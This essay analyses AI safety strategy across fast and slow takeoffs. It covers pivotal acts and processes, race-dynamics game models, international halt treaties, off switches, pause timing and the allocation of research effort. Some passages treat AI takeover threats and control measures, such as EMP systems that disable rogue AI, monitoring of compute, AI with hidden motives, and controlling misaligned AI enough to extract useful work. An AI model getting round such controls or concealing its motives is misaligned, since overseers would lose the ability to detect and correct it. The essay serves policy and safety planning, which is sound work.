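AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thinks humanity needs a large change of course, but he doesn't want one company or one AI to bring it about. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he gives the example of an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet far more secure, including satellites and household devices, and has a network of emitters that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any machine that seems to be running a rogue AI. Imposing this system on the world would be a pivotal act if one institution did it, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a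 part.

A process can happen one piece at a time, so no single step changes the whole world or gives anyone overwhelming power. Critch admits that such a process would require solving a great many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that people will solve them.

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Other readers argued that software that can recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so a superhuman hacker could probably get into it. They added that a false alarm could send a pulse into another country.

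Spreading the work over many actors makes abuse less likely but a missing part more likely. If ten governments each have a 90 percent chance of finishing their part in time, the chance that all ten finish is only 35 percent. A missing part matters little for secure software, because each repaired system is safer whatever the others do, but it matters a lot for the emitters if a rogue AI can move to the one country that has none.

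### How planning a pivotal act could start a race

Critch objects to pivotal acts mainly because planning one can do harm for years before anyone performs it. If a company intends to burn everyone else's GPUs, its competitors will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will try to build powerful AI first. The company would also have to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might someday use a stolen AI against the company.

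In a discussion of Critch's earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one critic objected that Critch hadn't shown these problems to be worse than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that nobody can judge a pivotal act apart from the intention to carry it out, because a project built for that purpose would cause fear and panic long before it was ready.

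The forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* models the worry as a game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If neither races, both get 0. Racing leads with probability *p* to a catastrophe, which both value at −1. If at least one races and there is no catastrophe, the developer that builds the first safe AI gets *u*₁ and the other gets a smaller amount, *u*₂.

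In the first version of the game, whoever succeeds first immediately controls all other AI development, as after a pivotal act. The world then takes the risk *p* only once, even if both developers race. In the second version, nobody gains such control, so the world takes two separate risks if both developers race.

For example, let *u*₁ be 1, *u*₂ be 0.6 and *p* be 60 percent. The table gives the average result for one developer, depending on what its rival does.

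| Developer's choice | Rival races, first success controls everyone | Rival races, two separate risks | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.28 | −0.71 | −0.20 |
| Hold back | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, holding back is better in both versions. If the rival races, the better choice depends on the version. When whoever succeeds first controls everyone, joining the race adds no danger and gives an even chance of winning, so joining is better for any *p* below 1 and any difference between *u*₁ and *u*₂, however small. A promise to use the victory generously therefore doesn't remove the incentive to race. When the two risks are separate, joining is better only if *p* is below (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + 2), which is 11 percent here.

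In the first version, two outcomes are stable at these values. Either both developers race or both hold back, and each would prefer that both hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains that players in this kind of game, a stag hunt, will choose the better outcome if each is sure the other will too. Credible inspections could therefore stop a race that neither side wants. They would not be enough if the risk were lower. If *p* were 30 percent, a developer would gain by racing even if it knew its rival was holding back.

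The model supports Critch, but it leaves a lot out. A second developer probably adds danger even when the first success decides the outcome, because both developers hurry. AI companies are already racing for commercial reasons, so a plan for a pivotal act would intensify a race more than start one. The plan's effect would be greatest late in the schedule, when a small lead could give one company control.

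### Whether people should discuss such plans

One commenter on Critch's post welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to stigmatising pivotal acts. The commenter argued that many people think such an act will be necessary, but most keep quiet for fear of the reaction. If they are right, nobody will have compared the options carefully, and somebody may rush into a bad plan at the last minute.

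The commenter also distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. Early in the COVID pandemic, American regulators blocked some tests. This prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Forbidding pivotal acts might likewise make each AI project less dangerous but leave the world in more danger.

Another commenter saw only a 2 to 5 percent chance that the solution would be an act planned as a pivotal act. In this person's experience, the stigma on LessWrong is instead against gentler proposals, which people there dismiss as unworkable. The commenter thought the disagreement came largely from different assumptions about continuity and the likelihood of catastrophe by default. People who think disaster is nearly certain have less to lose from a drastic gamble. The first commenter rejected the word "gamble"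 and compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock.

The two concerns are compatible, since Critch's argument is mainly about what companies intend to do. Researchers who will never control a powerful AI can compare such plans in public without giving anyone much reason to race, whereas a company that quietly adopts one gives its rivals a reason. Open discussion is also much more useful early, because if people wait until somebody is able to act, perhaps in month 21 of the schedule, they will have three months or less.

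### Kosoy's AI defence system

Kosoy's *AI alignment metastrategy* describes three ways to get an "AI defence system", which could be a network that disables unaligned AI or a set of measures that prevents anyone from building it.

- On the conservative route, which she prefers, people stop as much work on AI capabilities as they can, develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and test it in steps of increasing ambition. They deploy the defence system only when the theory has passed.
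- On the incrementalist route, developers find an advance in capability, align the new system and check that they have succeeded. If the system is strong enough, they use it for defence. If not, they look for the next advance.
- On the "butlerian" route, people postpone powerful AI indefinitely and have to build the defence system without its help.

Kosoy thinks the conservative route will fail if other developers build a dangerous AI first, and she says the theory is still far from complete. The route is therefore poorly suited to a two-year takeoff unless something else slows the other developers down. The butlerian route avoids relying on powerful AI, but she expects it to be harder than solving alignment.

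The leading AI companies say they follow the incrementalist route. Kosoy's first objection is that careless competitors can immediately build on a new capability if it becomes known before its developer has aligned it. She also doubts that developers can tell whether they have aligned a system, since they lack tools that reliably detect unintended motives. And if one discovery changes how AI works, earlier alignment methods may no longer apply.

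Even when progress is perfectly smooth, the schedule could leave a developer with a defence that is strong for a year and a half and then falls behind within weeks. Suppose the developer uses only AI that has been through one three-month round of safety work, so its defence system is always three months older than the newest AI. The defence system then has 84 percent of the newest system's capability in month 12, half in month 21, and about a third in month 22.5.

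Defenders might still succeed with weaker AI, because they have far more computers and can prepare in advance. But preventing anyone from building the newest AI would be safer than trying to contain it afterwards, and Kosoy's definition also covers prevention.

### Spending a lead on alignment

A leading developer could also pause work on making its AI more capable and use it for safety research instead. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they need and how much time they provide. Plan A allows about ten years, given strong international cooperation. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its lead of two to nine months.

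If each iteration takes three months, Plan A has room for 40, Plan B for between four and twelve, and Plan C for at most three. Help from AI would increase these numbers. If a company with a seven-month lead paused in month 21, it would get two full iterations at human speed, or five if AI had shortened all of each iteration except one month of human work.

The company can use its lead only once. If it pauses in month 12, its AI is weak enough to be fairly safe, but less useful for research. Seven months later its competitor has caught up, and both go through the fastest part of the schedule at the same time. If it waits until month 21, it has an AI four times as capable, but it has to trust that AI with the work. It may also misjudge where it is on the schedule and pause too late.

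Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that a short pause with automated research would be enough. Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Developers would also need an AI that was already aligned, or controlled well enough to do useful work against its inclinations, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely.

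These doubts seem strongest for Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a responsible leader willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. But the closest competitor may be another American company only weeks behind, in which case the leader would be overtaken before it could complete one iteration. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

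### A halt agreed by states

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international agreement that prohibits the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted one in detail. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval and monitoring. Anybody with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

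If it held, this would stop everyone from building the AI that Yudkowsky fears, so it would be as decisive as melting the world's GPUs. But it doesn't require powerful AI, because governments can control the chips and data centres that AI developers need. As MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* points out, only a few companies can make advanced chips, and a new supply chain would probably take more than a decade to build. Large data centres use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can find them. If somebody hid 200,000 chips in a mountain and powered them with diesel, about 20 tanker trucks would have to arrive every day, and inspectors could notice them without being cleverer than AI researchers.

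In 2021, Yudkowsky was pessimistic about what people could do unaided, on both technical and political grounds. The proposal answers the technical concern better than the political one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet, and hope that leaders will find it once they understand the danger. Christiano also warns that such coordination has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and countries had much less reason to cheat.

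The halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous AI, because running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives countries 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find their AI chips and move them into declared facilities. If dangerous AI were due in month 21 of the schedule, governments would have to negotiate the treaty, ratify it and bring it into force by month 17. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START nuclear weapons treaty on and off for nine years.

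Delay also makes the limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a permitted training run of 10^24 operations could achieve what once took 9 × 10^24, more than twice the computation used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. If AI were doing the research, the limits could go out of date much sooner.

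MIRI therefore suggests preparing for a halt before governments agree to one. The first priority in MIRI's *The Problem* is an international "off switch", for which governments would locate the hardware, confine advanced AI work to a few monitored sites and decide in advance who can order a shutdown. The switch might win wider support than a ban because it would also help in smaller emergencies. Building it early would move the slow work into the first year, so governments would later need only to decide on the halt.

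A slowdown is another possibility. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that even with this delay, world output could double every year.

The effect of slowing takeoff depends heavily on which part governments slow down. If they made every doubling in the schedule take five times as long, the first four would last more than nine years, and the fourth would have room for two and a half iterations. If they only required every doubling to take at least a year, the first four would last four years, and each would have room for four iterations. The second policy gives developers more time where they need it, with much less total delay, but governments would have to measure capability well enough to enforce it.

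One participant in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's agreement considered the slowdown in practical safety research a major disadvantage of a long halt. If alignment researchers need to experiment on more capable systems, they could gain decades without having those systems to study.

States would also need a way to end the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specifies when it should end completely. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months is short notice for a treaty, but it is longer than the third doubling in the schedule.

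### Whether governments can act in time

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies have until 31 December, three months after the signing, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing. On 23 November, António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework by late 2027, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

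The next table places these responses on the schedule, assuming that everyone meets the deadlines.

| Response | Months needed | Finished if begun in month 0 | Finished if begun in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hire auditors under the Accord | 3 | Month 3 | Month 21 |
| Minimum standards under the Accord | 4 | Month 4 | Month 22 |
| Countries find and move their chips under MIRI's draft treaty | 4 | Month 4 | Month 22 |
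| Global framework requested by the UN | 12 | Month 12 | Month 30 |
| A treaty that takes as long as START | 108 | Month 108 | Month 126 |

If governments start at the beginning of the schedule, everything except a treaty that takes as long as START did will be ready before the second doubling. If they wait until month 18, AI capability will have doubled again by the time companies have hired their auditors, and the audits will still have to be done. The UN framework would come six months after the series of doublings ends.

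Talks between the United States and China have moved quickly by diplomatic standards. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to “super intelligence” dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

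Two months of high-level contact produced an agreement in principle. Late in the schedule, two months would be longer than the entire fourth doubling. The incident channel may be more useful than a faster negotiation, because either government can use it within hours once it exists.

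## Choosing a strategy before the speed is known

A treaty, an incident channel or a plan for a pivotal act takes time to prepare, so people have to begin before they know how long takeoff will last. They may pick a strategy that suits the wrong speed. How much this should worry them depends on how likely that mistake is and how badly each strategy would do at a speed it doesn't suit.

Let *q* be the probability of a fast takeoff. Preparing a pivotal act is the better choice if

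*q* × (its advantage in a fast takeoff) > (1 − *q*) × (its disadvantage in a slow takeoff)

In an invented example, preparing a pivotal act gives people a 15 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe in a fast takeoff and a 30 percent chance in a slow one. Relying on gradual strengthening gives them a 5 percent chance in a fast takeoff and a 60 percent chance in a slow one. The pivotal act is 10 points better if takeoff is fast and 30 points worse if it is slow, so it is the better choice only if *q*, the probability of a fast takeoff, exceeds 30/(10 + 30), or 75 percent. If *q* is 30 percent, Christiano's figure from 2021, gradual strengthening has a 43.5 percent chance overall and the pivotal act 25.5 percent.

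The threshold moves a long way when one of the four chances changes and the other three stay as they were.

| Chance that changes | From | To | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 75% |
| Pivotal act, fast takeoff | 15% | 8% | 91% |
| Pivotal act, fast takeoff | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Pivotal act, slow takeoff | 30% | 55% | 33% |
| Gradual strengthening, slow takeoff | 60% | 35% | 33% |

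So two people can agree that a fast takeoff has a probability of 50 percent and still choose different strategies. Somebody who thinks a pivotal act would do better than gradual strengthening even in a slow takeoff should prefer the pivotal act whatever *q* is. This is close to Yudkowsky's position, so evidence about speed alone would not change his mind. But planning a pivotal act may intensify the race, and any estimate of how the act would do in a slow takeoff has to include that effect.

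The inequality treats *q* as fixed and the choice as all or nothing. In practice, people can divide their work between the two cases, and some of them may be able to change *q*.

### Where extra safety work matters most

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades, to attract far more safety work than a fast one lasting months or less. The public would see the problem coming, as it does with climate change, and the total amount of work might grow by a factor of hundreds. Researchers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times as valuable.

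They concluded that people who can influence events should generally push towards a slow takeoff, but that safety researchers should focus their current work on fast ones, because fewer other people will help if takeoff is fast.

The invented case shows why changing the odds matters so much. Lowering *q* from 50 to 40 percent raises the overall chance of success with gradual strengthening by 5.5 points, from 32.5 to 38 percent. At a *q* of 50 percent, preparing a pivotal act would add only 5 points, even if it did no harm in a slow takeoff.

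Pushing towards a slow takeoff can lead to odd recommendations. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates how the brain works. It would be hard to understand and control, so people worried about safety have argued against it. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be slow to improve itself, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this might be a reason to prefer it. They also warned that publicising the power of self-improvement could encourage developers to try it.

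An obvious objection to their advice to researchers is that fast takeoffs may be nearly hopeless. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment in a fast takeoff and 100,000 in a slow one, and each doubling of the workforce raises the chance of success by a fixed number of percentage points. If that number is the same at both speeds, one more researcher raises the chance of success about 100 times as much in the fast takeoff as in the slow one.

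If *q* is 30 percent, aiming at fast takeoffs remains the better choice as long as a doubling is worth at least 2.3 percent as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. If a doubling adds 5 points in a slow takeoff, it has to add only 0.12 of a point in a fast one. The advice therefore fails only if a fast takeoff is very close to hopeless, and Shah's rough figure of an 80 percent chance of catastrophe is far from that. The conclusion is weaker if slow takeoffs attract fewer people than Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected. With 10,000 people instead of 100,000, a doubling in a fast takeoff would have to add 1.2 points.

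This model also assumes that early work in a slow takeoff adds only a little to a large total, but that work may also train the people who do the rest. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers such effects in three scenarios, in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It predicts a slower takeoff if that date is later. Before that date, researchers can train successors, and donors can invest their money or raise more.

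Forethought estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, mainly because a small group is less likely to seize power. Concentrating on 2027 would therefore be justified only if someone could reduce the risk of takeover by 30 to 50 percent more with that date than with the 2035 date.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Donors probably don't, because new projects take time to put money to use and a slow takeoff might let donors hire large numbers of AI researchers. These are rough estimates, but the distinction is sensible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice suits people whose work can be ready in a year better than people whose main contribution is money.

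### What a researcher should work on

Shlegeris argued in 2022 that people who already worry about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research in a fast takeoff. If so, they should pick technical problems and try to solve them. In a slow takeoff, they will share the work with many more researchers who come later at AI companies and fix many problems for commercial reasons. The early researchers should then look for problems the later ones will neglect, which requires predicting which problems will be obvious, to whom, and when.

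Shlegeris had changed his mind for this reason about some well-known proposals, such as having two AIs debate each other so that a human can judge their claims. He had come to think that developers would use simple versions of such methods anyway. On that view, the useful early work is to find out where the simple versions stop working.

Wentworth objected that a slow takeoff may not make the danger more obvious, because companies will train their systems in ways that hide problems. One reply was that people do notice when a widely used system is slightly misaligned, just as most machine-learning researchers had noticed that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks. Wentworth answered that Facebook changes its measure of success when users complain, so the remaining faults are the ones nobody notices or traces to the feed.

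Another commenter doubted that commercial fixes would carry over at all. An engineer might make a self-driving car behave well with a thousand separate patches, such as a small built-in preference for looking at street signs, but none of them would help align a more general AI.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued that some work has to start early whatever the takeoff speed. If takeoff lasts *N* years, research that takes *N* + 1 years will finish too late unless it starts before takeoff, even if *N* is large, and adding people doesn't shorten every task. Everyone with enough computing power also has to accept the results and apply them, and acceptance can take decades, as it did for the theories of evolution and plate tectonics. If somebody could prove that present methods can't produce safe AI, it would be much better to have the proof now than in five years.

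A reader cited bias in machine learning as a concern that had gained wide acceptance in about five years. Byrnes answered that people had agreed to worry about bias but had not settled on what to do about it. He wanted AI safety to become like bridge-building, with established methods that the law requires and everybody follows.

Byrnes is right that some research can't wait, but Shlegeris's question still helps identify which research that is. A problem that is hard to see and slow to solve, such as hidden motives, is a good choice even for somebody who expects a slow takeoff, because companies are unlikely to start on it by themselves.

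Long-horizon research may be useful in a fast takeoff even if people don't finish it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests that once AIs can do research, people could hand them the incomplete work and rely less on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. This only helps if the AIs are trustworthy enough to do the work, but it means long projects depend less on a slow takeoff than they seem to.

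### Whether anyone can choose the speed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many people at the company thought the safest combination was an early arrival of AGI and a slow takeoff. If they were right, a company could make takeoff safer by moving faster now.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs the argument without fully endorsing it:

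1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with jumps.
2. It is more likely if AGI arrives soon.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments can respond to them.
4. People can get through such a takeoff safely.

A late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be even safer, so the case for an early arrival depends on the claim that it makes a slow takeoff more likely. One reason to believe this is that a handful of Western companies led the field at the time, and most of them took the risk seriously. They might agree to slow down more easily than a larger group that included Chinese companies. The other reason is compute overhang, which is existing computing power that developers have not yet used to build stronger AI. If they stopped training larger models for two years while the available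 computing power tripled annually, they could then make a ninefold jump at once.

One commenter roughly estimated that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by three months, assuming that better algorithms matter about as much as better chips. The pause would then be worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another commenter guessed that for alignment research, a month during takeoff is worth ten months before it. In that case, a six-month pause would be worthwhile only if it shortened takeoff by less than 18 days.

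So the case depends heavily on how much progress catches up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for precedents for this catch-up in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good one. The closest was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend.

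AI Impacts suggests reasons why catching up is rare. Temporary bans often last, and governments seldom lift them completely. Investors and skilled people go elsewhere. Chipmakers would lose a major customer, so hardware would improve more slowly. That last reason is weak if a pause stops only training, because companies would still buy chips to run the models they have. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible, but thinks progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one.

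A pause may still help even if an overhang forms. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm from the claim that it helps less than it first appears. Losing three months of a six-month pause to the overhang supports only the second claim, unless the later months are worth at least twice as much as the earlier ones.

A more basic objection is that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff. They have some control over when AGI arrives, but takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Soares made a similar point to Altman in his comments on a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* argues that releasing a series of weaker systems would not smooth out the sharp changes he expects.

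*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that using all the available chips doesn't prevent an overhang. When a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power could also discover algorithms that need far less.

Altman's later actions made the argument harder to defend. In early 2024, Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman's plans to expand the chip supply would increase the danger Altman had described. OpenAI announced Stargate a year later. Altman also said in early 2025 that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years before, according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*.

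Forethought's 2026 analysis contradicts the second step, since Forethought expects a later arrival to go with a slower takeoff. If improving AI is difficult, AGI will come late and progress after it will be slow too. The software feedback loop is also faster than the one through building chip factories, and AI will probably automate it earlier. But these are partly reasons to expect a slow takeoff if AGI turns out to be far off, and they don't show that delaying AGI on purpose would slow the takeoff.

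There is better evidence that permanent limits on compute would slow takeoff. In one calculation using the AI Futures Project's model with Kokotajlo's settings, takeoff lasts about 16 months by default. If the computing power for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, takeoff would last more than five years. If it stopped growing in 2029, takeoff would last about four years. The calculation assumes nobody lifts or evades the limits.

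### Fast now, slow later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a newer argument for speed that doesn't rely on spare chips. He recommends that in many cases developers reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. He argues that safety research is slow before AGI because nobody yet has the system to study. Once it exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their research. He models a burst of very rapid safety progress lasting weeks to months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. The best pause in his model often lasts between a few months and a few years.

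Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. On life expectancy alone, launching it immediately is better than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. People who also care about future generations would accept much longer delays.

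The plan also requires that somebody can pause at exactly that point. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that this would be harder than pausing now because human-level AI would be so profitable that companies would resist stopping. Human-level AI would also help small groups do secret AI research, which inspectors would struggle to find. Dickens acknowledges that mass unemployment might turn the public strongly against AI and make a pause easier.

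Dickens's objection to Bostrom's plan is most convincing for a fast takeoff. On the two-year schedule, a developer that waits until month 21 has to arrange a pause while AI capability is doubling within six weeks. Bostrom's plan looks much better if an agreement to pause is already in place by then, but that would mean people had done most of the difficult work early, as Dickens recommends.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) proposes a brake that governments could tighten or loosen. They would cap the total computing power an AI company spends on research and development, tax computing use below the cap progressively, and limit individual training runs as a safeguard. The essay argues for moving slowly through the range of capabilities where safety work is most useful. A complete pause before that range might not provide any more time within it.

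Nobody knows exactly where the range begins. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* therefore suggests slowing down as soon as possible, so that the amount of progress AI made in 2025 would take five to ten years. This avoids having to time a pause, but it means a long delay even if the danger turns out to be small.

### Measures for one speed or for all

The inequality at the start of this section also applies to individual measures, most of which have much lower thresholds than a pivotal act. If a measure raises the chance of success by 10 points in a fast takeoff and lowers it by 1 point in a slow one, it is worth taking whenever *q* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. A measure that helps at both speeds is worth taking at any value of *q*.

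Protecting models from theft helps at either speed. In a fast takeoff it keeps a careless competitor from acquiring the leader's AI overnight, and in a slow one it limits how many people hold dangerous systems. MIRI's proposed off switch would also help at either speed. Governments might never need to use it in a slow takeoff, but their records of where the chips are would help them enforce ordinary rules. Research on detecting hidden motives is useful in both cases too. All of this has to be finished before a fast takeoff begins, so the possibility of one makes the work more urgent.

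Other measures help only if AGI comes early, or only if it comes late. Forethought's examples for an early AGI include investing in the leading AI companies and writing detailed plans that use techniques available today. For a later one, it mentions recruiting students, supporting politicians early in their careers and helping to build up AI safety work in China. The value of these measures depends more on how many years remain before takeoff than on how long takeoff lasts. A student who starts a degree now could contribute to safety work during a fast takeoff in 2040, but not during a slow one that is over by 2029.

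Passing laws in response to accidents works only if takeoff is slow enough for legislators to act between one accident and the next. The ability to stop every other developer by force is useful mainly in a fast takeoff.

When a short and a long period seem about equally likely, it may be better to prepare for the short one. A commenter on *Broad timelines* expects work aimed at an early AGI to remain useful if AGI comes late, more so than the reverse. A plan that takes three months also works if there are three years. But this doesn't apply to measures that do lasting damage if the danger comes later than expected, for example by provoking a race or using up the public's patience with a premature pause.

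### What should change a person's mind

A person should decide in advance which observations would count as evidence of a fast takeoff. An observation that is three times as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one heading for a slow takeoff raises a *q* of 30 percent to 56 percent. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises it to 79 percent, just above the threshold in the invented case.

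| Observation | Which strategy it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With a fixed number of chips, each doubling of AI's research ability takes less time than the last | A decisive act or an early halt | Progress would accelerate even without new hardware |
| The leader's unreleased models pull steadily further ahead of its competitors' | A decisive act or an early halt | A lead of a few months could soon overpower everyone else |
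| World output grows by 6 percent a year or more while people still direct most AI research | Gradual strengthening | Weaker AI is transforming the economy first |
| After a long pause in training, a company's progress resumes at its old rate | Pausing early | Spare computing power did not cause a jump |
| Corrections still work in tests that developers kept separate from training | Gradual strengthening | Developers are removing causes and not just symptoms |
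| Defenders find no affordable protection against one important attack | A halt or a decisive act | More time would only postpone the problem |

The items in the last two rows provide little evidence about takeoff speed, but they change the chances of success at a given speed. This can move the threshold as much as new evidence moves *q*.

Outsiders can't make the first two observations without access to AI companies' internal work, so supporters of either strategy would benefit from an agreement that gave independent testers regular access.

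The evidence also has to arrive early enough to act on. On the two-year schedule, the quarterly gain in capability first jumps between months 12 and 15, so acting on the jump in month 15 leaves nine months. Waiting until month 21 to confirm that the third doubling was shorter than the second leaves only three months, less than MIRI's draft treaty allows for moving the chips.

One fast quarter could be noise, so in month 15 it would justify preparation more easily than drastic action. Governments could start preparing the off switch at a *q* far below 75 percent. If progress then slowed again, they could leave the chips running and would have lost some money and effort.
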